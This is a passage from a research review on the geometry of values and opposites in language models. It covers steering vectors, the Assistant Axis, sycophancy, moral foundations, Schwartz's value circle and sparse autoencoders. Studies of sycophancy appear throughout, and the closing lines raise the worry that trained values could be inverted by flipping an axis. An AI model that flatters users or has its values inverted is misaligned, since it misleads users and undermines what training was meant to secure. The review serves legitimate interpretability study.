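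Incoherence can also make subtraction look more successful than it is, since garbled text expresses little evil or flattery. General ability tests may not reveal the problem. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text was incoherent, probably because a multiple-choice test requires little writing. Anthropic did find lower MMLU scores, but in models that had first received extra training, so the results are not directly comparable.

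### The Assistant Axis

Some axes have only one clearly defined end. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares the default character of three chat models with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions per role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that stayed fully in character. The *Assistant Axis* is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average of these role averages.

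This axis closely matches the main direction in which the roles differ, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The default assistant lies almost at one end of that direction, near roles such as reviewer, consultant and analyst. It is somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions of variation.

At the other extreme are characters with little in common:

| Model | Roles furthest from the assistant on the main direction |
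|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic |
| Qwen 3 32B | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |

A hermit is no more the opposite of an assistant than a trickster is. The negative direction of the axis points from the assistant towards the average of all the roles, which may not resemble any one of them.

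Steering gives the same impression. Lu and colleagues told the models to act as researchers, lawyers and other roles close to the assistant, then asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually took on the role but still identified as an AI. When steered slightly away from the assistant, they were more likely to adopt the role completely. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style, whatever the role. The far end therefore has some pattern, since many of the distant characters are dramatic or supernatural, but the result depends on the steering strength, the prompt and the model.

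### Sycophancy and its opposites

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) tested several candidates for the opposite of sycophancy, using role vectors from the Assistant Axis project. Each vector is the average activation for a role minus the average activation for the default assistant. Three of the roles are critical (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) and three are agreeable (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator).

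The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Kelkar and colleagues measured the log-odds of the agreeing answer. For comparison, they built a vector specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 questions on other subjects and subtracted that too.

Adding the critical roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as this purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The Qwen figure needs caution because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in that model, by an average of 0.76 in log-odds with wide variation, though they had little effect in Gemma. If almost any disturbance weakens a model's tendency to agree, steering will reduce sycophancy more easily than increase it.

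The vectors for the critical roles don't seem to point opposite to the sycophancy vector. All the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to it, with cosines between −0.17 and 0.17, and in Gemma the critical ones if anything pointed slightly toward sycophancy. The method could explain some of this, since Kelkar and colleagues computed the sycophancy vector at the last token of the prompt, while the role vectors are averages over whole answers. But a model can evidently become less sycophantic without moving far backwards along this sycophancy direction.

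It can also do so without becoming contrarian. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims. With the skeptic or judge vector added, Qwen still gave the correct fact in all 16 cases. When a user said that water is a chemical element, the skeptic-steered model respectfully disagreed and called it a compound, as the unsteered model had.

A role or trait vector does not reliably do what its name suggests. Adding the contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, subtracting it did. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, all mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence vector changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52.

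Adding the agreeable roles did not produce a matching increase in sycophancy. In Gemma, their average effect was only +0.03 in log-odds and was inconsistent between runs. A ceiling probably does not explain this, because Gemma agreed with the user only 60% of the time without steering. Qwen agreed 84% of the time, and Kelkar and colleagues suggest that this left little room for an increase, though that would limit the percentage and not the log-odds. Qwen was also not a clear test, because the pacifist vector made it repeat itself endlessly and the strengths chosen for the other two vectors steered it away from their roles.

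The Assistant Axis suggests another explanation. Let r be the average for a role, R the average over all roles and A the average for the default assistant. Then

r − A = (r − R) + (R − A).

The first part is specific to the role, and the second is the Assistant Axis reversed, which is the same for a skeptic and a peacekeeper. Suppose that moving away from the assistant lowers sycophancy by 0.3 in log-odds, and that the specific part lowers it by another 0.3 for a skeptic but raises it by 0.3 for a peacekeeper. The skeptic vector then has a total effect of −0.6, and the peacekeeper vector has no effect. Agreeable and critical roles could therefore be opposites even though their measured effects differ in size. Kelkar and colleagues chose these vectors to move the models away from their sycophantic default. Repeating the experiment with only the role-specific part, r − R, would show how much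 of the asymmetry comes from that choice.

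## Moral foundations and Schwartz's values

The opposite of valuing safety could be not caring about it, or caring more about something that conflicts with it, such as freedom. Moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of values, both from psychology, use these different kinds of opposite, and researchers have drawn on both theories to choose which value directions to look for in language models.

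In Moral Foundations Theory, moral judgement draws on five or six domains, each named for a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and in some versions liberty and oppression. Psychologists still dispute the theory, as Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, but language model researchers widely use its categories.

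Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values describes things people want, such as security, achievement or self-direction (the freedom to think and act for oneself). Schwartz placed these values on a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes the circle with two axes, one setting openness to change against conservation and the other setting concern for others against power and achievement. Each of the 12 conflicts it derives from these axes, such as power against universalism, is between two things people want.

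### Negating a value and choosing a rival

A sentence can be "against" security in several ways:

| Sentence | Relation to security |
|---|---|
| "The new locks made the street safe" | Security attained |
| "Burglars broke in again last night" | Security lost |
| "She never gives safety a thought" | Indifference |
| "She would rather be free than safe" | A competing value wins |

The second and third sentences negate security in different senses, and only the fourth expresses a rival value. If a researcher computes a security direction by subtracting activations for indifferent text, the opposite direction should correspond to indifference. If the researcher subtracts activations for text about freedom instead, the opposite direction corresponds to freedom only because the researcher chose freedom as the contrast.

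Datasets often ignore some of these distinctions. The labelling instructions in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), for example, give a sentence the same value label whether it shows the value attained or constrained. The first two sentences in the table would both be labelled "security", so a direction trained on such labels would put safe streets and burglaries at the same end.

### Topic and side

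The same problem affects the moral foundations. Suppose that, measured from neutral text, the activation for a kind act is t + k and the activation for a cruel act is t − k. Here t stands for the topic of how people treat one another, and k for the side the act is on. A researcher could compute a "care" direction in four ways:

| Comparison | Resulting vector |
|---|---|
| Kind acts minus neutral text | t + k |
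| Cruel acts minus neutral text | t − k |
| An equal mix of kind and cruel acts minus neutral text | t |
| Kind acts minus cruel acts | 2k |

The third vector represents only the topic. Subtracting it from a story about a kind nurse would make the story less about how people treat one another, but not make the nurse cruel. The fourth vector represents only the side, so subtracting it could make the nurse cruel. The first two vectors combine topic and side, and are nearly identical if t is much longer than k.

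*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the fourth type of comparison, but with word vectors instead of a model's activations. Its method, FrameAxis, draws an axis between virtue words and vice words for each foundation. Most work on activations uses one of the other types of comparison.

### Directions for the moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used just over 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, and a similar number in which someone breaks an ordinary social convention. For each foundation, they took the average activation for its scenarios and subtracted the average for either the convention-breaking scenarios or those of other foundations.

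The examples Yu and colleagues give for "care" all describe cruelty, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. The "care" vector is therefore computed by subtracting activations for breaches of convention from activations for cruel acts. Both kinds of act are bad, so the subtraction probably removes much of the badness and leaves mainly the topic. Yu and colleagues say that these vectors encode the presence of a foundation, and that steering with the "care" vector changes how much a response is about care.

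The vectors also detect the foundations in ordinary text, but not very well. When the researchers projected onto them Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, the base models' median AUC at the best layer ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority.

To test causation, they added or subtracted each vector, at up to a fifth of the typical activation length, while the models filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the vector raised the foundation's score and subtracting it lowered the score, with a nearly linear effect. This count is weaker evidence than it appears, because they picked the layer with the best positive response for each combination. Small changes to the activations in any direction tend to have roughly linear effects, so many random vectors would probably pass this test at some layer too.

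At the largest strength, the reported slopes imply a change of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 points in that of Mistral-7B. But a model that became indifferent to suffering would score as low on care as one that approved of it.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* matches moral and neutral text more closely. Its dataset has 240 pairs, 40 for each of six foundations, and each pair contains a moral sentence and a neutral one with similar length, grammar and subject matter. The directions are the weights of linear probes trained on three OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. However, the study treats "care/harm" as a single category, so it did not measure virtue and vice separately either.

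The cosines between the six moral directions were all positive and averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts with their own matched neutral sentences. The moral directions therefore share something that the method alone does not produce. This could be moral relevance or just emotional charge, since the study did not separately test sentences that were emotional but not moral.

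No two foundations had opposite directions, even those that often conflict. Care and authority had a cosine of 0.19 in a middle layer of the smallest model. The study also trained probes on dilemmas, such as one about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Care and authority together explained only 12% of the squared length of each dilemma direction, and they contributed about equally to that part. This is consistent with the model representing care and authority as separate considerations rather than as two ends of one axis.

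A better test would need separate examples of each virtue and vice, along with matched neutral text. Kilov and colleagues have already made part of this material, a set of 1,000 scenarios divided into ten categories, one for each of the five virtues and five vices. They used the scenarios only to study models' answers, not their activations.

Yu and colleagues also tested a vector made by subtracting the authority foundation from the care foundation. They predicted that adding it would raise scores for benevolence and universalism on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values, and lower scores for tradition and conformity. The changes had the predicted sign in 76% of 84 combinations of model and outcome, where chance would give about half. The outcomes overlap, since two of the six are summary scores, and results varied widely between models. Four models matched every prediction, including the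 one about political views, while the base version of Mistral-7B matched none. So in many models, this vector affects a trade-off between competing values. But because the vector was defined as care minus authority, this is not evidence that care and authority are opposites.

### Why a circle needs two dimensions

On a single axis, any two unit vectors point in either the same direction or opposite directions. If self-direction and conformity are at the two ends, there is no place for a value unrelated to both. A circle solves this by adding a second dimension. A value at angle θ has the vector (cos θ, sin θ), and the cosine similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them.

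Abootorabi and colleagues used a version of Schwartz's circle with 20 values, 18° apart. For the freedom to determine one's own actions, it predicts these similarities:

| Compared with | Angle | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement and novelty | 18° | 0.95 |
| Control of material resources | 90° | 0 |
| Equality and justice for all | 90° | 0 |
| Obeying rules and laws | 180° | −1 |

On an evenly spaced circle, each value has one exact opposite, two perpendicular values and 16 at other angles. Subtracting the vector for freedom of action should therefore increase obedience to rules, leave the desire for wealth or justice unchanged, and reduce the desire for novelty almost as much as the desire for freedom. The even spacing is an idealization, because the circle fits human questionnaire data only approximately.

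Two earlier studies give mixed evidence that models represent such a circle. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) examined axes for ten Schwartz values that represented what a model's own values and its prompted values have in common. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variance among these axes, and the values formed clusters that matched Schwartz's broader groups. The axes for the difference between the model's own and prompted values did not form a circle.

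*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) also found that values in the same group had similar vectors, but so did some supposedly opposing values, such as security and self-direction. The paper describes this as a conflict with human values. A simpler possibility is that all the vectors share a large component for expressing values in general.

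### Comparing steering vectors with the circle

The most detailed comparison is *Steering Geometry* (September 2026). Abootorabi and colleagues assembled 26,428 questions, each with an answer that expresses one of the 20 values and a supposedly value-neutral answer. Nearly all the questions came from an existing collection of arguments that people had labelled by value. The researchers used 200 questions per value to compute a vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each, and calculated the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. They then measured the rank correlation between these cosines and the ones the circle predicts.

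They did this with several steering methods. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant:

| Source of the vectors | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, using sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations for the value-expressing answers | 0.22 | 0.13 |
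| Vectors optimised on behaviour (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.51 is substantial, but the circle explains only about a quarter of the variation in the cosines. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from 20 vectors. Still, the result is probably not due to chance. Plain differences of means gave 0.50 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the correlation rose steadily with model size, from 0.25 to 0.46 across four sizes of Qwen3.5. The correlation also hardly changed when the researchers used new questions or had a model paraphrase every question and answer.

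One check did reduce the correlation. Many of the arguments are labelled with several values, and compatible values are presumably more likely to occur together, so neighbours on the circle could have similar vectors partly because they come from similar arguments. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the best correlation in the table fell from 0.51 to 0.31, even though about half of the examples still had several labels. The correlation for raw activations fell from 0.22 to 0.12.

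The vectors optimised on behaviour had almost no relation to Schwartz's circle, yet they could steer nearly as well. Two of the three methods raised the rate at which the model chose the value-expressing answer by 8.9 and 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for a difference of means. One of them trained a single vector so that adding it favoured one answer and subtracting it favoured the other. This vector does not need to represent a rival value, because subtracting it only has to favour the other answer to the same question. Subtracting a vector can therefore steer the model effectively even if the vector does not point away from the value on the opposite side of the circle.

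### How much opposition remains after centring

Centring forces the 20 vectors to have about the same average cosine as the circle, but it does not force the correlation. The correlation shows that opposing values are less similar than neighbouring ones. It does not show that they point in opposite directions, because it would be just as high if neighbouring values had cosines of 0.9 and opposing values had cosines of 0.5.

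Abootorabi and colleagues also report that, in the base model, the average cosine was about 0.39 higher between values in the same family than between values from opposing groups. On a perfect circle, the difference would be around 1.5. If the pattern in the model is a weakened version of the circle, it is about a quarter as strong, and opposing values have an average cosine of roughly −0.2. If part of the gap comes from values in the same family sharing a topic, as personal and societal security do, opposing values are even closer to perpendicular.

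Before centring, their cosine could easily be positive. Suppose a fraction g of each original vector's squared length is common to all 20 values, and the rest has a cosine of −0.2 for an opposing pair. The original cosine is then

g − 0.2(1 − g),

which is above zero whenever g is more than one sixth. A shared component of this size is likely because of how the researchers made the "value-neutral" answers. For nearly all the questions, these answers are counterarguments. They say, for instance, that a proposal is impractical, has harmful side effects or rests on a false claim. Every value vector therefore includes a component for supporting a proposal instead of criticizing it.

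Centring removes most of that component, but the counterarguments could also have introduced some opposition into the vectors. For example, a criticism of a strict rule may well mention the freedom the rule takes away. The researchers manually checked 100 generated answers and judged 89% valid. The others failed mainly because they still expressed the value or differed too little from the original.

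The evidence supports a weak version of Schwartz's circle, in which rival values are further apart than compatible ones. It does not establish that any pair of rival values lies at opposite ends of a single axis.

### Steering one value and measuring the others

In the last test in *Steering Geometry*, a behavioural one, Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model towards each value in turn and measured how often it chose answers expressing each of the other 19. According to the theory, steering towards freedom of action should make the model choose answers expressing nearby values more often and answers expressing obedience to rules less often.

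For vectors computed from differences in activations, the effect tended to decline with distance around the circle. The rank correlation between closeness and average effect was 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen3.5-9B, depending on the method, and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the behaviour-optimised vectors, it was only 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and was negative in Llama. Across both models and all seven methods, vectors that matched the circle better also tended to have more circle-like effects on behaviour (a correlation of 0.84). However, improvement on the target value predicted these effects almost as well (0.78), and both correlations are based on only 14 data points.

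These figures don't show whether opposing values fell. Some vectors have stronger effects than others and some values are easier to promote, so the researchers subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each value. This makes some of the remaining effects negative even if every score went up. Suppose steering towards freedom raises novelty by 9 points, obedience by 3, and the average value by 6. Subtracting that average leaves +3 for novelty and −3 for obedience, so obedience appears suppressed even though its score rose. A general rise like this is plausible because all the vectors probably push the model towards supporting a proposal over criticizing it.

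The test also covered only steering *towards* values, so it doesn't show whether steering a model away from self-direction would make it argue for conformity or only make it stop arguing for freedom.

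## How sparse autoencoders represent opposites

A difference of means depends on which two sets of text a researcher compares. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) avoids that choice by learning thousands of directions from ordinary, unlabeled text. Researchers then work out what each direction represents. Most SAEs cannot give a direction a negative value, so even if a model has an axis from happy to sad, an SAE may not represent it as a single direction.

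### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or *latent*, has a direction and, for any given token, an activation strength. The SAE processes an activation x in three steps:

1. The *encoder* gives each latent a score, uᵢ = eᵢ · x + cᵢ, where eᵢ is the direction that the latent reads and cᵢ is a constant.
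2. An activation function sets most scores to zero, which leaves the strengths zᵢ. A ReLU removes negative scores, a JumpReLU removes everything below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the k highest scores.
3. The *decoder* multiplies each strength by the latent's output direction dᵢ and adds everything up: x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ, where b is a fixed offset.

Training adjusts all of these numbers so that x̂ is close to x and few latents are active. All three activation functions, as SAEs normally use them, produce strengths that are zero or positive.

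Suppose a model stores sentiment along a unit vector d, with a value of +2 for praise, −2 for criticism and 0 for neutral text. Here is how two kinds of dictionary would encode it, with b = 0:

| Text | Value on the axis | ReLU latent with direction d | ReLU latent with direction −d | One signed latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | +2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Criticism | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

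With only the first ReLU latent, the SAE would reconstruct criticism as neutral text, with a squared error of 4. Adding the second latent removes the error but uses two dictionary entries for a single axis, while a dictionary that allows negative coefficients needs only one.

Training for sparsity favours the pair of latents, although a non-negative dictionary could also use just one. If b were −2d, a single latent with strengths of 4, 2 and 0 would reconstruct all three kinds of text, but it would be active on every neutral token. If 80% of tokens are neutral and the rest are evenly split between the two opposites, the single latent would be active on 90% of tokens and the pair on 20% in total.

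The two latents' directions still lie on one line, with a cosine of −1. So the requirement that latent activations be non-negative can explain why "happy" and "sad" are separate latents, but not, by itself, why their directions would be unrelated.

### Antonyms in Gemma Scope

In an informal experiment, researchers used automatic labels to find 20 pairs of latents with opposite meanings in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The pairs came from layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model. When several latents matched a concept, the researchers compared every combination.

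The average cosine between antonym latents was close to the average for 20 random pairs, for both encoder and decoder directions. As a check, the researchers compared each latent's encoder direction with its own decoder direction. Those cosines averaged 0.72 to 0.76, so the method could detect a relationship where one existed.

A search of the whole dictionary for the most opposed latents found some pairs with cosines near −1, but their labels were usually unrelated. In layer 10's most opposed pair (−0.99), one label was about titles containing "Great" and the other was about converting measurements. The labels in the next pair (−0.96) were about sports injuries and celestial bodies.

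In a small steering test, the researchers added a "happy" latent, a "sad" latent or a combination while the model answered "How are you?" GPT-4o compared 20 answers per setting with unsteered ones. The table counts answers that moved from one emotion to the other under the emotion they ended with:

| Vector added | Happy | Sad | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sad | 6 | 9 | 5 |
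| Minus happy | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Minus sad | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Sad minus happy | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Happy plus sad | 6 | 3 | 11 |

This comes close to the strict causal test, because each vector represents one pole and the judge could answer "neutral". Subtracting "happy" mostly left the answers neutral, as one would expect of a unipolar concept. But adding "happy" produced only 8 happy answers, so the steering may have been too weak. Each setting had 20 answers to a single question, so chance could easily explain the difference between 9 sad answers for "sad" and 14 for "sad minus happy".

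A signed axis could also be present without making the cosines clearly negative. Suppose the "happy" latent is v + h and the "sad" latent is −v + g, where v is valence and h and g are the parts specific to each word. If v, h and g are perpendicular and h and g are each five times as long as v, the cosine is −1/26, or about −0.04, which is hard to tell from chance. "Sad minus happy" is then −2v + g − h, with twice the negative valence of "sad" alone, while "happy plus sad" has no valence. The steering results fit this account, but they also fit two separate features if subtracting "happy" only removes the mild cheerfulness of an ordinary reply.

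Unreliable labels are another problem. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 random latents from one dictionary in Gemma Scope 2, a later collection for Gemma 3. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the latent most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label. If the labels in the original Gemma Scope are similarly unreliable, some of the 20 antonym pairs were probably not antonyms, and some of the "unrelated" opposed pairs may have been related.

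### Pairs of latents that share a line

Many SAEs contain the kind of pair the worked example predicts. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied *dense* latents, mostly in Gemma Scope. These latents are active on more than 10% of tokens. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine between the two encoder directions by the cosine between the two decoder directions. A latent's score was its highest product with any other latent. For example, a partner with cosines of −0.97 in both comparisons gives a score of 0.94.

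Most of the latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would score just as high, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. The trend also held in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

They then tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The lines that these pairs reconstruct are therefore in the model's activations. An SAE would be expected to split each line into two latents, because its latents cannot take negative values.

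However, few of these lines seem to connect opposites in the ordinary sense. Sun and colleagues identified kinds of dense latent that track, for example, position in a sentence or paragraph, parts of speech, the first letter of the next word, and how uncertain the model's prediction is, but they list none for sentiment, truth or harm.

One kind of latent pair seems to change its meaning from text to text. In one text, the first latent of a layer 12 pair was active on facts about a casino, and the second on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference. Steering towards one latent often moved the continuation towards that latent's topic in the text. For 11 such pairs, a judge rated 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when shown examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when shown examples from other texts.

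The sign in these pairs seems to indicate which of two current topics is active, so the meaning at one end has no fixed opposite at the other. This might also explain some of the odd pairs in the antonym test, because a label based on a few strong examples would describe whatever topics those texts happened to contain.

### Dictionaries that allow signs

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) removed the constraint that scores be non-negative in *AbsTopK*. Their SAE keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the scores are 3, −2.5, 1 and −0.5 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5.

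SAEs with signed latents were trained on four small models and tested on sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". One latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". This shows that a single signed latent can separate two contrasting words, but the example doesn't include a neutral case such as "person" or show how common such latents are.

Zhu and colleagues also compared SAE latents with a difference of means as ways to make models respond more safely to harmful requests. These are the scores on HarmBench, a collection of such requests, where higher is safer:

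| Model and layer | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

AbsTopK was the best SAE in all four settings, but it beat the difference of means in only one, and the two never differed by more than a point. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were within 0.3 points of each other. All the steering was towards safety, so the experiment didn't test whether reversing the latent would have the opposite effect.

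AbsTopK consistently beat the non-negative SAEs on two of six other tasks, and results on the other four were mixed. One of the two tasks involves removing a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a 2026 audit has questioned the reliability of those two tasks.

The comparison also favoured AbsTopK by giving it more directions. All the dictionaries for a given model had the same number of latents, but AbsTopK's latents are signed, so each one provides two directions, d and −d, and this alone could improve its results.

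### How often the two sides are opposites

Wieciech and colleagues dealt with this by giving their signed SAE half as many latents as the non-negative SAE they compared it with. Each signed latent stays at zero unless its score passes a positive or negative threshold. They trained the signed SAE on activations from three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 16,384 latents, the fraction of variance it explained was at most 0.025 lower than that of a non-negative SAE with 32,768, and sometimes slightly higher. Its share of latents that were never used was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

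Signs are thus an efficient way to compress activations, even when the concepts are not opposites. Suppose two features are equally common, are never active together, and have unit directions with a cosine of c (zero or negative). Wieciech and colleagues show that replacing both directions with the best single signed direction loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites, 20% for features with a cosine of −0.6, and half for perpendicular features. An SAE with too few latents may therefore put two unrelated features on one latent despite some loss.

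Two language models judged a sample of 150 latents that were active on both sides, to measure how often the two sides had opposite meanings. The judges read text from each side without knowing which side or method it came from, then classified the relation between the sides. They reached a consensus on 135 latents, of which only 2 (1.5%) had sides with opposite meanings. One of these had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other.

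The judges called the two sides unrelated for 64% of the latents, almost the same share as for random pairings of text (65%). The shares were similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and for the most opposed pairs in a non-negative SAE (63%).

The judges were not very sensitive. When both sets of text came from the same side of a latent, they recognised a relation only 75% of the time, and only 36% of the latents had two sides that both judges could at least partly interpret. But they identified all four clear pairs of opposites that the researchers included as a check, so opposition is probably rare in these dictionaries. Sentiment or truth could still have a signed axis, because the audit sampled latents of every kind, and most things a model represents, such as a programming keyword or a surname, have no opposite.

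The number of two-sided latents also depends heavily on the SAE. Wieciech and colleagues counted a latent as two-sided if it was active on at least 32 tokens on each side and its strengths there varied enough to measure. In the residual stream, with dictionaries of equal size, the shares were:

| Model | Sign-aware gated SAE | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 48% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 8% | 100% |

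Both SAEs learned from the same activations, so these differences must come from the SAEs themselves. AbsTopK keeps the largest scores whatever their sign, and the projection onto almost any direction will be strongly negative for some tokens. A researcher who took two-sided latents as a sign of bipolar concepts could conclude that nearly all of SmolLM3's features are bipolar or that hardly any are, depending on which SAE they used.

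Wieciech and colleagues tested steering by setting each latent to a strongly positive and then a strongly negative value, and measuring how each setting changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A score of 1 means that the two changes were exact opposites. The average score was 0.83 for their signed latents, but −0.35 to −0.49 for random directions of the same size, because steering in either direction damaged the model's predictions in similar ways. So reversing a signed latent generally reverses its effect on the output. But the two sides of a signed latent rarely have opposite meanings, so opposite effects on token probabilities are not enough to show that a model represents two concepts as opposites.

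In the most opposed pairs from the non-negative SAE, by contrast, strengthening either latent changed the probabilities in similar ways, with scores of −0.38 to −0.71. This would be surprising if the two directions were nearly opposite, since adding one would then be almost the same as subtracting the other. The most opposed partner available for a latent can still be far from its exact opposite.

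### Reversing a one-sided latent

In a non-negative SAE, a latent never has a negative strength during training, so nothing in training determines what its reversed direction should mean. Meng and colleagues examined this by having a language model describe directions in words. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B to produce a short description of a latent when they added its direction to the model's activations. Then they subtracted the direction instead:

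| Description when added | Description when subtracted |
|---|---|
| lessons learned | lesson plan |
| recent events | dates and years |
| accessing information or services | to do |
| more information | how to do something |

The reversed descriptions stay near the original topic, and none of them is an opposite. However, these are selected cases, and "lessons" and "recent events" have no obvious opposites. The model was also trained to describe only unreversed directions, so its descriptions of reversed ones may be unreliable. Latents for happiness, safety or honesty would make a better test.

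Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a case in which a reversed latent did represent a specific feature. Bal trained a toy network that could store unrelated features as antipodal pairs, then trained a TopK SAE on its activations. Features 1 and 8 had a cosine similarity of −0.9998 in the network, and the same SAE latent was the closest match for both. That latent was active whenever feature 1 was present, but never in 500 samples that contained feature 8.

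Yet manually giving this latent a negative value activated feature 8, whose output changed 310 times as much as the others did on average. All five antipodal pairs that Bal found in two SAEs followed this pattern. Reversing the latent is a precise way to produce feature 8, but a researcher who monitored only the latent's strength would never detect that feature.

The SAE may still have had a separate latent for each of the two features. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the highest *absolute* cosine, and this method would have missed a second latent that pointed towards feature 8 with a slightly lower cosine. The dictionary had room for one, with 128 latents for 8 dimensions, and the SAE had to reconstruct feature 8 somehow. The result is best read as a reason to check the sign when matching latents to concepts.

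A similar ambiguity appeared in a published SAE for GPT-2. Of 83 concepts that Bal tested, 8, including astronomy, cryptography and law, matched the same latent most closely, some with a positive cosine and some with a negative one. Bal leaves open whether this latent has several meanings or the concept vectors were poor.

### Separating the model from the tool

One-sided latents are weak evidence that a model's concepts are unipolar, because a non-negative SAE produces them even from a perfect signed axis. Two-sided latents are also weak evidence of bipolar concepts, because AbsTopK produces them almost everywhere. The low cosines between antonym latents are more informative because the non-negativity constraint alone would not cause them, though faulty labels or large word-specific components could.

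A more decisive experiment would train both kinds of SAE on the same activations and examine how each represents one well-understood pair, such as praise and criticism. It would use texts that people had labelled as positive, negative or neutral, not automatic labels for the latents. The main possibilities predict different results:

| What the model represents | Non-negative SAE | Signed SAE |
|---|---|---|
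| One signed axis | Two latents with a cosine near −1 | One latent: positive for praise, negative for criticism, near zero for neutral text |
| Two separate features | Two latents with a cosine near 0 | Two latents, one for each pole |
| A signed axis plus large word-specific parts | Many latents for particular words, with cosines near 0 | One latent for the axis and others for the words, or only the latter |

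The second row assumes that the signed SAE has enough latents, because one that is too small might merge two unrelated features. Researchers could test this by adding artificial features to the activations, some on a signed axis and some separate, and checking whether each SAE recovers them correctly.

The removal experiment that Sun and colleagues ran on dense latents could help distinguish the last two rows. A researcher would remove the positive-minus-negative direction from the activations and train a new non-negative SAE. If the new SAE again learned latents for praise and criticism, but they no longer separated positive from negative text in unfamiliar wording, then the old latents had shared a valence axis alongside their word-specific parts. If the new latents still separated the two kinds of text, the model must also store the difference outside the removed direction, and separate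 features would be more plausible. None of these studies has tried this with a value-laden concept.

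## Whether shared axes make trained values easy to invert

Developers train chatbots to be honest, helpful and harmless. If a model stores each of these values on a signed axis, that training might also make the opposite values easy to produce, because anyone who finds the axis only has to change a sign. A similar worry that doesn't depend on geometry had already spread in 2023.

### The Waluigi effect

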